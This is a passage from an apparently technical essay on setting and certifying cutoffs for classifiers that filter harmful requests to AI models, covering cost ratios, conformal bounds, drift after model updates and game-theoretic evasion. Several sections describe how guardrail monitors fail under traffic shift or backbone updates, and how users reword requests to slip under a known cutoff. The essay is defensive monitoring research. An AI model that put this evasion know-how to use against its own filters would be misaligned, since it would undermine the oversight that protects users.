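Lower scores are better. With a cap of 0.2% and a base rate of 1%, each false alarm above the cap counts as much as five misses, while those below it don't count. A fixed cost ratio avoids this jump. It also lets a better classifier reduce both kinds of error, whereas under a cap on false alarms, once the filter has reached the cap, any improvement goes only to reducing misses. For most operators, it is sensible to choose the cutoff using a fixed cost ratio, add a cap only where an outside party imposes one, and work out the cost ratio that the cap implies.

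Sometimes an operator has to cap both error rates, and no single cutoff can satisfy both limits. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, solve this by leaving uncertain cases undecided. On criminal reoffending data, an ordinary Neyman–Pearson classifier kept one error rate near its 25% limit, but the other was well above 25%. Their method brought both rates below 25% among the cases it decided.

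That measure can mislead an operator whose undecided cases go to reviewers. In the running example at r = 20, the best escalation band lets through 80 harmful requests a day, compared with 160 for the best single cutoff. But with the band, the filter decides only 460 of the 1,000 harmful requests automatically, so its error among decided cases is 17%, slightly worse than the single cutoff's 16%. If the reviewers are reliable, the number to limit is the share of all harmful requests that get through.

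### What ConformalGuard's cap costs

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, show how a certified cap can be worthwhile at one cost ratio and harmful at another. They used language models to detect phishing and spam in a collection of 39,935 emails, with a target of at most 1% false alarms. They set aside 2,000 legitimate emails and computed for each new email

p-value = (1 + number of legitimate emails that score at least as high) ÷ (2,000 + 1).

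The filter flags the email if its p-value is 0.01 or less, which means that at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate emails look at least as suspicious as it does. The p-value shows where the email ranks among legitimate emails, not the probability that it is harmful.

| Classifier | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Share caught |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Certified | 0.8% | 87.5% |
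| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Certified | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The change pays if the false alarms it prevents cost more than the misses it adds. Brom and Li use a similar break-even ratio to compare rules for escalation. For Claude, with 2% of emails harmful, it is

r = (0.98 × 0.032) ÷ (0.02 × 0.063) = 24.9.

Per 10,000 emails, the certified threshold prevents about 314 false alarms and adds about 13 misses. Measured in false alarms, this is a small net gain of 62 at r = 20 but a net loss of 946 at r = 100. The break-even ratio is about 25, compared with only about 2 for GPT-4o. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o at this operating point because it catches too little. In their data, 71% of the harmful emails are spam, for which a ratio below 25 seems reasonable, though it would be harder to defend for phishing.

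The ordinary threshold's false-alarm rate for Claude was four times the target, and chance can't explain the gap. Bista and colleagues set the threshold on 1,705 legitimate emails, which gives a standard error of only about 0.24 percentage points at a rate of 1%. The likelier cause is that Claude returned just 11 different scores. If many emails share the score at the threshold, the filter must flag all of them or none. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave exactly the same results as the raw scores, because neither can separate tied emails. More varied scores helped with GPT-4o, where averaging three randomised runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the share caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the certified false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%.

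### A bound on expected cost

An operator who prices both errors may still want a certificate, and can get one by bounding each error rate and adding the results with their costs:

upper limit on cost = (1 − b) × upper limit on false-alarm rate + r × b × upper limit on miss rate.

To be 95% confident that both bounds hold, the operator computes each at 97.5% confidence. Each bound then has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%.

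Suppose reviewers label 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests from the running example. At the 0.048 cutoff, the filter wrongly flags 14 of the harmless ones and misses 160 of the harmful ones. The upper limits are 2.3% for false alarms and 18.4% for misses. If the operator knows that the base rate is 1%, the daily costs are:

| r | Estimated cost | Certified upper limit | Margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
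| 1 | 1,550 | 2,500 | 950 |
| 20 | 4,590 | 6,000 | 1,410 |
| 100 | 17,390 | 20,700 | 3,350 |

At r = 20, the operator can be confident that this filter is better than no filter, since letting everything through would cost 20,000 a day.

The margin is wider than necessary because both error rates are unlikely to be near their upper limits at once. A normal approximation gives a limit of about 5,300 at r = 20, but without a finite-sample guarantee. Splitting the 5% unevenly helps little. At r = 100, assigning four fifths of it to misses lowers the limit by only 0.3%. Whatever the split, the operator must fix it before seeing the labels.

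The calculation also depends on a representative sample of harmful requests. Attacks written by testers may be harder or easier to catch than those users send. A random sample of traffic avoids this problem and doesn't require a known base rate, because the operator can directly bound the shares of all requests that are false alarms and misses. But among 2,000 random requests, the operator would expect about 27 false alarms and only 3 misses. With those counts, the limit at r = 20 is 10,700 a day instead of 6,000.

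### Choosing the cutoff and certifying its cost

Conformal risk control doesn't apply directly to total cost, because it requires an error that moves in only one direction as the cutoff rises. Raising the cutoff increases misses and reduces false alarms, so their weighted sum can rise or fall. In the running example at r = 20, the daily cost falls as the cutoff drops from 0.50 to 0.048, then rises again at 0.0099. An operator who picks the cutoff with the lowest estimated cost tends to get one that happened to do well in the sample.

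Learn then Test, which met its guarantee in all 190 of Brom and Li's evaluations, also works for total cost. The operator lists the candidate cutoffs in advance and, for each one, tests the null hypothesis that its cost is above the limit. The simplest correction for testing several cutoffs divides the permitted error among them, as Jawad and colleagues do with prompts. For the sample above, choosing among four cutoffs raises the certified limit from 6,000 to about 6,400, and choosing among 100 raises it to about 7,200.

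Rava and Gang also mention using confidence bands that hold at every cutoff at once. A standard band based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would add about 4.3 percentage points to each error rate here. That margin is far too large for a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, and the cost limit would be about 9,700.

The operator can avoid the correction by choosing the cutoff from 1 ÷ (1 + r) before collecting the certification labels, because only one cutoff then needs a certificate. If the calibration was poor, the certified cost will be high but still valid.

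Conformal risk control does apply to a cost that moves in one direction, such as the total severity of missed requests. If the largest possible loss is B, dividing every loss by B, applying the rule and multiplying back gives

n ÷ (n + 1) × observed average loss + B ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit.

The correction is now B ÷ (n + 1), because the next request could be the worst kind of miss. With 2,000 randomly sampled requests and a miss cost of 20, it adds 0.01 per request, or 1,000 a day. With the earlier mix of mild harms at r = 2 and grave ones at r = 200, it adds about 10,000 a day, almost as much as the total cost of the best pair of cutoffs, 11,105. If the worst miss costs ten times as much, the operator needs about ten times as many labels to keep the correction the same.

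A certified cost also doesn't show that the chosen cutoff is the best one. Salako, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Assessment of Bayes-"sub"optimal Binary Machine Learning Classifier Risk*, study this problem for systems that combine several classifiers, using pneumonia diagnosis and the detection of defects in concrete. They find that sampling error in the training data, sampling error in the validation data, and the relative cost of the two errors all limit confidence that the chosen combination has the lowest cost. "Smoothed" combinations had the lowest risk and the tightest bounds, especially when the relative cost was very high or very low. This is plausibly because a few rare errors dominate the total cost at extreme ratios.

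In the running example, a sample of 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests would correctly rank the 0.048 cutoff ahead of the 0.20 cutoff about 99.9% of the time at a cost ratio of r = 20, but only about 63% of the time at r = 10. A wrong choice matters much less at r = 10, however, because the better cutoff saves only 100 a day.

### Which items to label

The cost ratio also changes how an operator should spend a labelling budget. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey sampling, gives the most precise estimate of a weighted total. It assigns labels to each class in proportion to its weight times the standard deviation of its errors:

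harmful labels : harmless labels = r × b × √(m × (1 − m)) : (1 − b) × √(f × (1 − f)),

where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate. The next table applies the rule to the running example, using the best cutoff for each r. The last column gives the number of randomly sampled labels needed for the same precision, as a multiple of the number under this rule.

| r | Cutoff | Share of labels for harmful items | Random labels needed |
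|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 13% | 3.6 times as many |
| 20 | 0.048 | 39% | 18 times as many |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 55% | 33 times as many |

Only 1% of a random sample would be harmful, so even an operator with equal error costs should label far more harmful items than random sampling would provide. The harmful share of the labeled sample rises more slowly than r because a lower cutoff also produces more false alarms, and estimating their rate then takes more labels. If the cutoff stayed at 0.048, the share at r = 100 would be 76%.

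The exact split matters little at high ratios. An equal split raises the standard error by 2% at r = 20 and by 24% at r = 1. The rule assumes all labels cost the same. If finding and labelling a harmful request costs four times as much, the operator should halve the ratio of harmful to harmless labels, which lowers the harmful share at r = 20 from 39% to 24%. An operator who only has to certify a cap on misses should spend the whole budget on harmful items, since harmless ones provide no information about the miss rate.

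### Setting the confidence level itself

Choosing a 95% confidence level is also a judgement about costs, because it limits one kind of mistake regardless of how often the other occurs. Drug regulators, for example, usually require a trial that an ineffective drug would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold that would minimise expected harm to patients. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer.

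In the working-paper version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) model the costs of errors in drug approval. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to side effects, which they rate at 0.07 per person on a scale where death is 1. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, which they rate at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assume that the drug is equally likely to be effective or ineffective before the trial. They also count harm from the trial itself, because participants may receive an ineffective drug and a longer trial delays an effective one. The best design therefore has 1,027 patients in each arm for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer.

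For a trial of a given size, setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero gives the best critical value:

critical value = d ÷ 2 − ln(cost of rejecting an effective drug ÷ cost of approving an ineffective one) ÷ d,

where d is the drug's assumed effect in standard errors. In the pancreatic cancer trial, d is 2.83 and the cost ratio is about 10. The critical value is then 0.60, which an ineffective drug would exceed about 27% of the time. With equal costs the figure would be 8%. Using the conventional 2.5% in this trial would be best only if approving an ineffective drug were about 4.7 times as bad as rejecting an effective one, which is hard to justify for a disease that kills nearly everyone who has it.

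The exact percentages depend on debatable inputs. Montazerhodjat and Lo use the same figure for side effects for every drug, although a toxic cancer drug may do far more harm than a mild one. They also assume even odds that each drug works, which is too high for a drug with weak early results. But the direction of the result is convincing, and regulators have moved a little towards this approach. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek report in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* that the agency's January 2026 draft no longer requires control of type I errors when a trial uses substantial prior information. Sponsors can then propose other criteria for success, including ones based on weighing risks and benefits.

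The same reasoning applies to approving a filter. Suppose a new filter is equally likely to have a miss rate of 0.2% (good) or 2% (bad), and the operator tests it on 299 harmful examples. The best number of misses to allow depends on how many times worse it is to approve a bad filter than to reject a good one. This ratio differs from r, which compares the two errors a filter can make on a request.

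| Approving a bad filter is worse by a factor of | Misses to allow | Chance of approving a bad filter | Chance of rejecting a good filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.22 to 2.2 | 2 | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| 2.2 to 23 | 1 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 23 to 230 | 0 | 0.24% | 45% |

The 95% certificate for a 1% limit allows no misses in 299 examples, so in this case it suits an operator who thinks approving a bad filter is between 23 and 230 times as bad as rejecting a good one. If the factor is 5, the operator should approve the filter even with one miss, although it would then fail the certificate. If the factor is above 230, even no misses in 299 examples doesn't justify approval, and the operator needs more labels.

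## When traffic, harms or users change after calibration

The certificates in the previous section hold only if future requests come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. That distribution can change soon after the filter goes live, for example when a news event brings new topics, a company updates the model under the filter, or some users work out what gets blocked. The old cutoff may then produce a different balance of errors, even if the error costs stay the same.

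### A new base rate

Suppose harmful requests in the running example rise from 1% to 3% of traffic, while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. Every calibrated probability is now too low, because it reflects the old base rate b. To correct it, the operator multiplies the odds of harm, p ÷ (1 − p), by the change in the base odds:

new odds = old odds × [b′ ÷ (1 − b′)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)],

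where b′ is the new base rate. The factor here is 3.06.

| Old probability | Corrected probability | Harmful requests a day | Harmless requests a day |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 1,140 | 20 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 630 | 88 |
| 0.30 | 0.57 | 450 | 343 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 300 | 882 |
| 0.02 | 0.059 | 240 | 3,841 |
| about 0.0009 | 0.0026 | 240 | 91,827 |

The cutoff for r = 20 stays at 0.048 because it depends only on the costs. The 0.02 group's probability rises to 0.059, so the filter should now flag it. Flagging it adds 3,841 false alarms and prevents 240 misses, which lowers the daily cost from about 10,930 to 9,970. At r = 20, the old decisions remain right for any base rate between about 0.45% and 2.4%.

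A change in the base rate shows up first in the number of flags, which rises from 2,200 to about 3,850 a day if the operator does nothing. From that number the operator can estimate the new base rate:

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share caught − false-alarm rate).

If a classifier flags 3.85% of requests, has a false-alarm rate of 1.37% and catches 84% of harmful requests, the estimated share of requests that are harmful is 3.0%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) addresses the same problem of estimating class shares for any number of classes.

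The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful traffic has changed. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable for many diseases, whose symptoms stay the same while their prevalence varies between hospitals. The assumption is less safe for a filter, because the number of flags would also reach 3,850 if the base rate stayed at 1% and an influx of chemistry homework raised the false-alarm rate to 3.0%. Raising every probability would then make the estimates worse. Labelling 100 randomly chosen flags would usually show which change had occurred, since about 65% of flags would be harmful if the base rate had risen and 22% if the false-alarm rate had.

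An operator who is unsure of the base rate needs good calibration over a wider range of probabilities. If the base rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 3%, the corrected cutoff at r = 20 corresponds to an old probability between 0.016 and 0.091, so the old probabilities have to be accurate throughout that range.

### Cutoffs that don't transfer

Several studies from November 2026 measured how false alarms change when harmless traffic changes but the cutoff stays the same. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that look for attacks in a language model's internal signals. Each cutoff was set to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. On a second collection of real prompts, the false-alarm rate was above 5% for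 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The small size of the Dolly sample (200 prompts) doesn't explain the gap, because equally small samples of real prompts gave cutoffs with fewer false alarms.

The detector's false-alarm rate was 2.3 to 5.4 times its target. The same multiples would raise false alarms in the running example from 1,360 a day to between 3,100 and 7,300.

A rule that raises no false alarms during calibration can still raise many when traffic changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, describes a rule that raised no alerts on 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. If those replies had been independent draws from future traffic, the Clopper–Pearson formula would have given an upper bound of 1.5% on the false-alarm rate. On new request templates and source formats, the rule flagged 7.8% of one model's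 harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's.

The model under the filter can also change while the traffic stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* covers small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states, with cutoffs set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In 18 comparisons before and after a model update, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten, with the largest rise from 1.01% to 15.12%. It fell by more than half in one, where the share of harmful prompts caught also dropped, from 74% to 37%.

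AUROC barely changed in any of these comparisons, so a team that monitors only how well the classifier ranks prompts would not have noticed a problem. A better check is to keep a set of harmless prompts, score them again after each update, and count how many exceed the cutoff. Across different layers of the models, this check flagged 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and did not flag 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. Resetting the cutoff using 1,000 stored harmless prompts required no new labels and returned the false-alarm rate to 1% in all nine cases from the paper's first round.

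A new cutoff can't help if the classifier no longer ranks harmful items above harmless ones. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers for requests with images on one benchmark and tested them on another. Cutoffs set for a 5% false-alarm rate produced rates of 55% to 80% in one direction and 1.7% to 13.6% in the other. Resetting the cutoffs on harmless items from the new benchmark restored the 5% rate, but the classifiers then caught on average only 6% to 14% of harmful items, compared with 34% to 89% for classifiers trained on that benchmark. At a base rate of 1%, a filter that flags 5% of harmless requests and catches 14% of harmful ones is better than no filter only if r is above about 34.

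New kinds of harm can have the same effect. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of one set of policy violations but 46% of attacks on AI agents, with nearly the same false-alarm rate. An operator therefore needs some labelled harmful examples from the new traffic as well as the stored harmless ones.

### Guarantees that fail for the rare class

A guarantee can hold for all items together and fail for the ones that matter. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, examined software that predicts the properties of possible drugs. It returns a set of labels for each compound, and standard conformal calibration promises that 90% of these sets contain the true label. The promise held overall, but coverage of the rarer class (the share of its compounds whose sets contained the true label) depended on how rare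 the class was:

| Task | Share of compounds in the rarer class | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, a threshold per class |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Crossing the blood–brain barrier | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| Cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

The reason is arithmetic. If overall coverage is exactly on target, then

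shortfall in the rare class = (common share ÷ rare share) × surplus in the common class.

In the blood–brain task, the common class was 3.26 times as large as the rare class, and its coverage was 8.1 points above target. This predicts a shortfall of 26 points for the rare class, and the measured shortfall was 25. In a safety filter where 1% of requests are harmful, the multiplier is 99, because there are 99 harmless requests for each harmful one. If overall coverage is at a 95% target, covering 95.5% of harmless requests would leave only 45.5% coverage of harmful ones.

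The fix is to calibrate each class separately, using only its own examples. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov calculated the benefit for 1,000 compounds from the rarer class in the blood–brain task. They scored a correct confident prediction as +1, a wrong one as −5, and sending an uncertain compound to the laboratory as −0.5. Utility was −1,336.6 with one threshold for both classes and +220.4 with a separate threshold for each.

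These utility figures leave out the common class, where errors increase. Overall coverage is about 90% with or without separate thresholds, so separate thresholds mostly move errors from one class to the other. For every 1,000 rare compounds, there are 3,257 common ones. Separate thresholds reduce the number of sets that exclude the true label by about 255 among the rare compounds and increase it by about 277 among the common ones. The change is worthwhile only if an error on a rare compound is worse than one on a common compound. This is usually true for a safety filter, where r is above 1. The certificates in the previous section already treat the two classes separately.

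An error limit set for a whole class can also fail for a group within it. In *When accuracy hides risk*, Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026) studied software that confirms during gallbladder surgery that the surgeon has a clear enough view to cut safely. They calibrated it to wrongly confirm at most 10% of inadequate views, but it wrongly confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos, which one of three experts had accepted. Certifying that group separately reduced the errors to 2, but the share of adequate views that the software confirmed in time fell from 35% to 10%.

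The same approach would let an operator certify each category of harm, or each language, separately. Each group then needs its own examples, so the minimum of 299 for a 1% limit on misses becomes 2,990 for ten groups.

### When a few misses do most of the harm

Severity can vary within a category as well as between categories. Suppose missing a harmful request is as bad as 10 false alarms for 99% of harmful requests, and as bad as 1,000 false alarms for the other 1%. Setting r = 20 roughly matches the average, but half of the potential harm comes from ten of the 1,000 harmful requests a day.

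At the 0.048 cutoff, the filter misses 160 harmful requests a day. If it misses grave and mild requests at the same rate, the total error cost is about 3,180 a day. If grave requests are harder to recognise and five of the ten get through, the cost rises to 6,550, although the miss rate is still 16%. An ordinary test would probably not reveal this, since 300 randomly chosen harmful requests would include only about three grave ones. To certify a 1% miss rate for grave requests, the operator would need about 29,900 random harmful examples, so collecting grave examples deliberately makes more sense.

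The flagging rule can take severity into account by using a separate probability and cost for each level of harm. The filter should flag a request when

sum over levels of (probability of that level × cost of missing it) > probability that the request is harmless.

If a request has a 1.9% chance of mild harm and a 0.1% chance of grave harm, allowing it costs 0.019 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.19 and flagging it costs 0.98, so the filter should flag it. A filter that used the average cost would allow it, because the total probability of harm, 0.02, is below the cutoff of 0.048. That filter would also flag a request with a 6% chance of mild harm and no chance of grave harm, even though allowing that request costs only 0.60 and flagging it costs 0.94.

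The operator can also set a separate cutoff for each request, as in Elkan's credit card example, with r equal to the expected cost of missing that request if it is harmful. The weak point is the 0.1% estimate, which takes thousands of labels to check.

### Users who respond to the cutoff

Harmful requests can also change because of the filter. Users who learn roughly what it flags may reword their requests to score below the cutoff. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025) describes social media users rewording posts to get around public moderation rules.

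Game theorists study such conflicts as inspection games, in which an inspector checks whether someone with a reason to break a rule has broken it. The applications listed in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) include arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple version. Suppose a user gains G if the filter misses a harmful request, loses K if the filter catches it, and gets nothing by following the rules. With a miss rate of m, breaking the rules doesn't pay if

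m < K ÷ (K + G).

The 0.048 cutoff in the running example has a miss rate of 16%, so it deters users whose gain is less than 5.25 times the penalty. A cutoff of 0.50 has a miss rate of 41%, so it deters users only if their gain is less than 1.4 times the penalty. The base rate therefore depends on the cutoff and on what happens after a flag. A refusal alone hardly affects the user, so it deters hardly anyone, but the threat of losing an account might deter more people.

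Deterrence complicates the decision to run a filter at all. Avenhaus derives the share of violations, x, at which inspecting only just pays for its false alarms. In the terms used here,

1 ÷ x = 1 + r × share caught ÷ false-alarm rate.

For the 0.048 cutoff and r = 20, x is 0.08%. If the filter deters so many people that the base rate falls below x, the filter appears to do more harm than good. An operator who switches it off for that reason will see the violations return. Avenhaus shows that an inspector does better by credibly committing to inspect, with a false-alarm rate just high enough that breaking the rules brings no gain. In that model nobody breaks the rules, so every flag is a false alarm. The benefit comes from deterring harmful requests, which don't appear in the filter's records because nobody sends them.

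In practice, a filter's miss rate on old traffic makes deterrence look stronger than it is. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, analyse statistical tests on data that the inspected party can manipulate. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) summarises their result that, for any given test, the violator chooses the method that the inspector is least likely to detect. The relevant miss rate for a filter is therefore the rate on the requests that are hardest to catch, which may be far above the average.

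Suppose users reword half of the 840 harmful requests that the filter now catches, so that they score 0.02. The group with that score then contains 500 harmful requests out of 4,420, or 11% rather than the 2% the score implies. Misses rise from 160 to 580, and the daily cost at r = 20 rises from 4,560 to 12,960. Lowering the cutoff would catch these requests for a while, but if users then reworded all 500 to score in the bottom group, only 0.6% of that group would be harmful, too few to make flagging it worthwhile.

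Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, work out where this process ends when the attacker also wants the attack to stay effective. The attacker imitates ordinary users, but only in the ways that preserve the largest reward. The defender switches at random between a few cutoffs, so the attacker can't be safe by staying just below a known one. The cutoffs apply to the attacker's potential gain, which supports being strictest about the most severe harms. Avenhaus similarly finds that inspectors should concentrate on the places where violators have the most to gain, because violators concentrate there too.

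With random cutoffs, a filter might pass a harmless request one day and block it the next. The model also assumes the defender knows the attacker's rewards. An operator can apply the part about severity without randomising anything.

### Why the guarantees lapse

Conformal guarantees require exchangeable data, meaning the next request could equally well have been any of those in the calibration sample. If users choose their requests after seeing how the filter behaves, that assumption fails, and so does the independence that the Clopper–Pearson bound requires. If 5% of harmful requests are new ones that always get through, a certified miss rate of 1% can rise to almost 6%. A cap on false alarms is less likely to fail this way, because people with harmless requests have little reason to study the cutoff.

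A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is about. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) and Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, look for guarantees that still hold when this happens. Mahrous and Di Pietro use a number L to limit the strength of the effect. When the classifier changes by some amount, the data distribution changes by at most L times that amount. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such setting unless it always answers "any label is possible". A filter like that would send every request to a reviewer. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires about 1 ÷ (1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9.

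These are worst-case results, and an operator would struggle to measure L without trying several cutoffs and waiting for users to react. The simpler practical advice is to let the traffic settle after changing the filter, then calibrate on requests that arrived after the change. Mahrous and Di Pietro show that the remaining loss of coverage is then at most L times the classifier's distance from the stable point. This advice assumes that users eventually stop changing their behavior in response to the filter, and determined attackers may not.

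The new sample has to include requests that the filter allowed, because the misses are among them. In the running example, reviewers would find about one harmful request for every 610 allowed requests they label at random. Labeling mostly requests that score just below the cutoff helps, but not with the misses that users have disguised best.

### Judging someone else's setup

A reader can check most of these problems by asking for six things. The middle column gives the answers for the running example.

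| Ask for | Running example | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of each error | A miss costs as much as 20 false alarms | The developer reports only accuracy, F1 or AUROC |
| The base rate | 1% of live traffic | The figure is the harmful share of a benchmark |
| The cutoff | 0.048, from r = 20 | It is 0.5 by default, or doesn't match the stated costs |
| Calibration near the cutoff | The harmful share among labelled requests scored from 0.02 to 0.10 | There is one calibration error for all scores |
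| The type of bound | At 95% confidence, the daily cost is at most 6,000 | "95% confidence" could refer to a score, an interval or a certificate, or the guarantee pools both classes |
| The date of the last recalibration | After the latest change to the model, policy or traffic | The cutoff is older than the model it protects |
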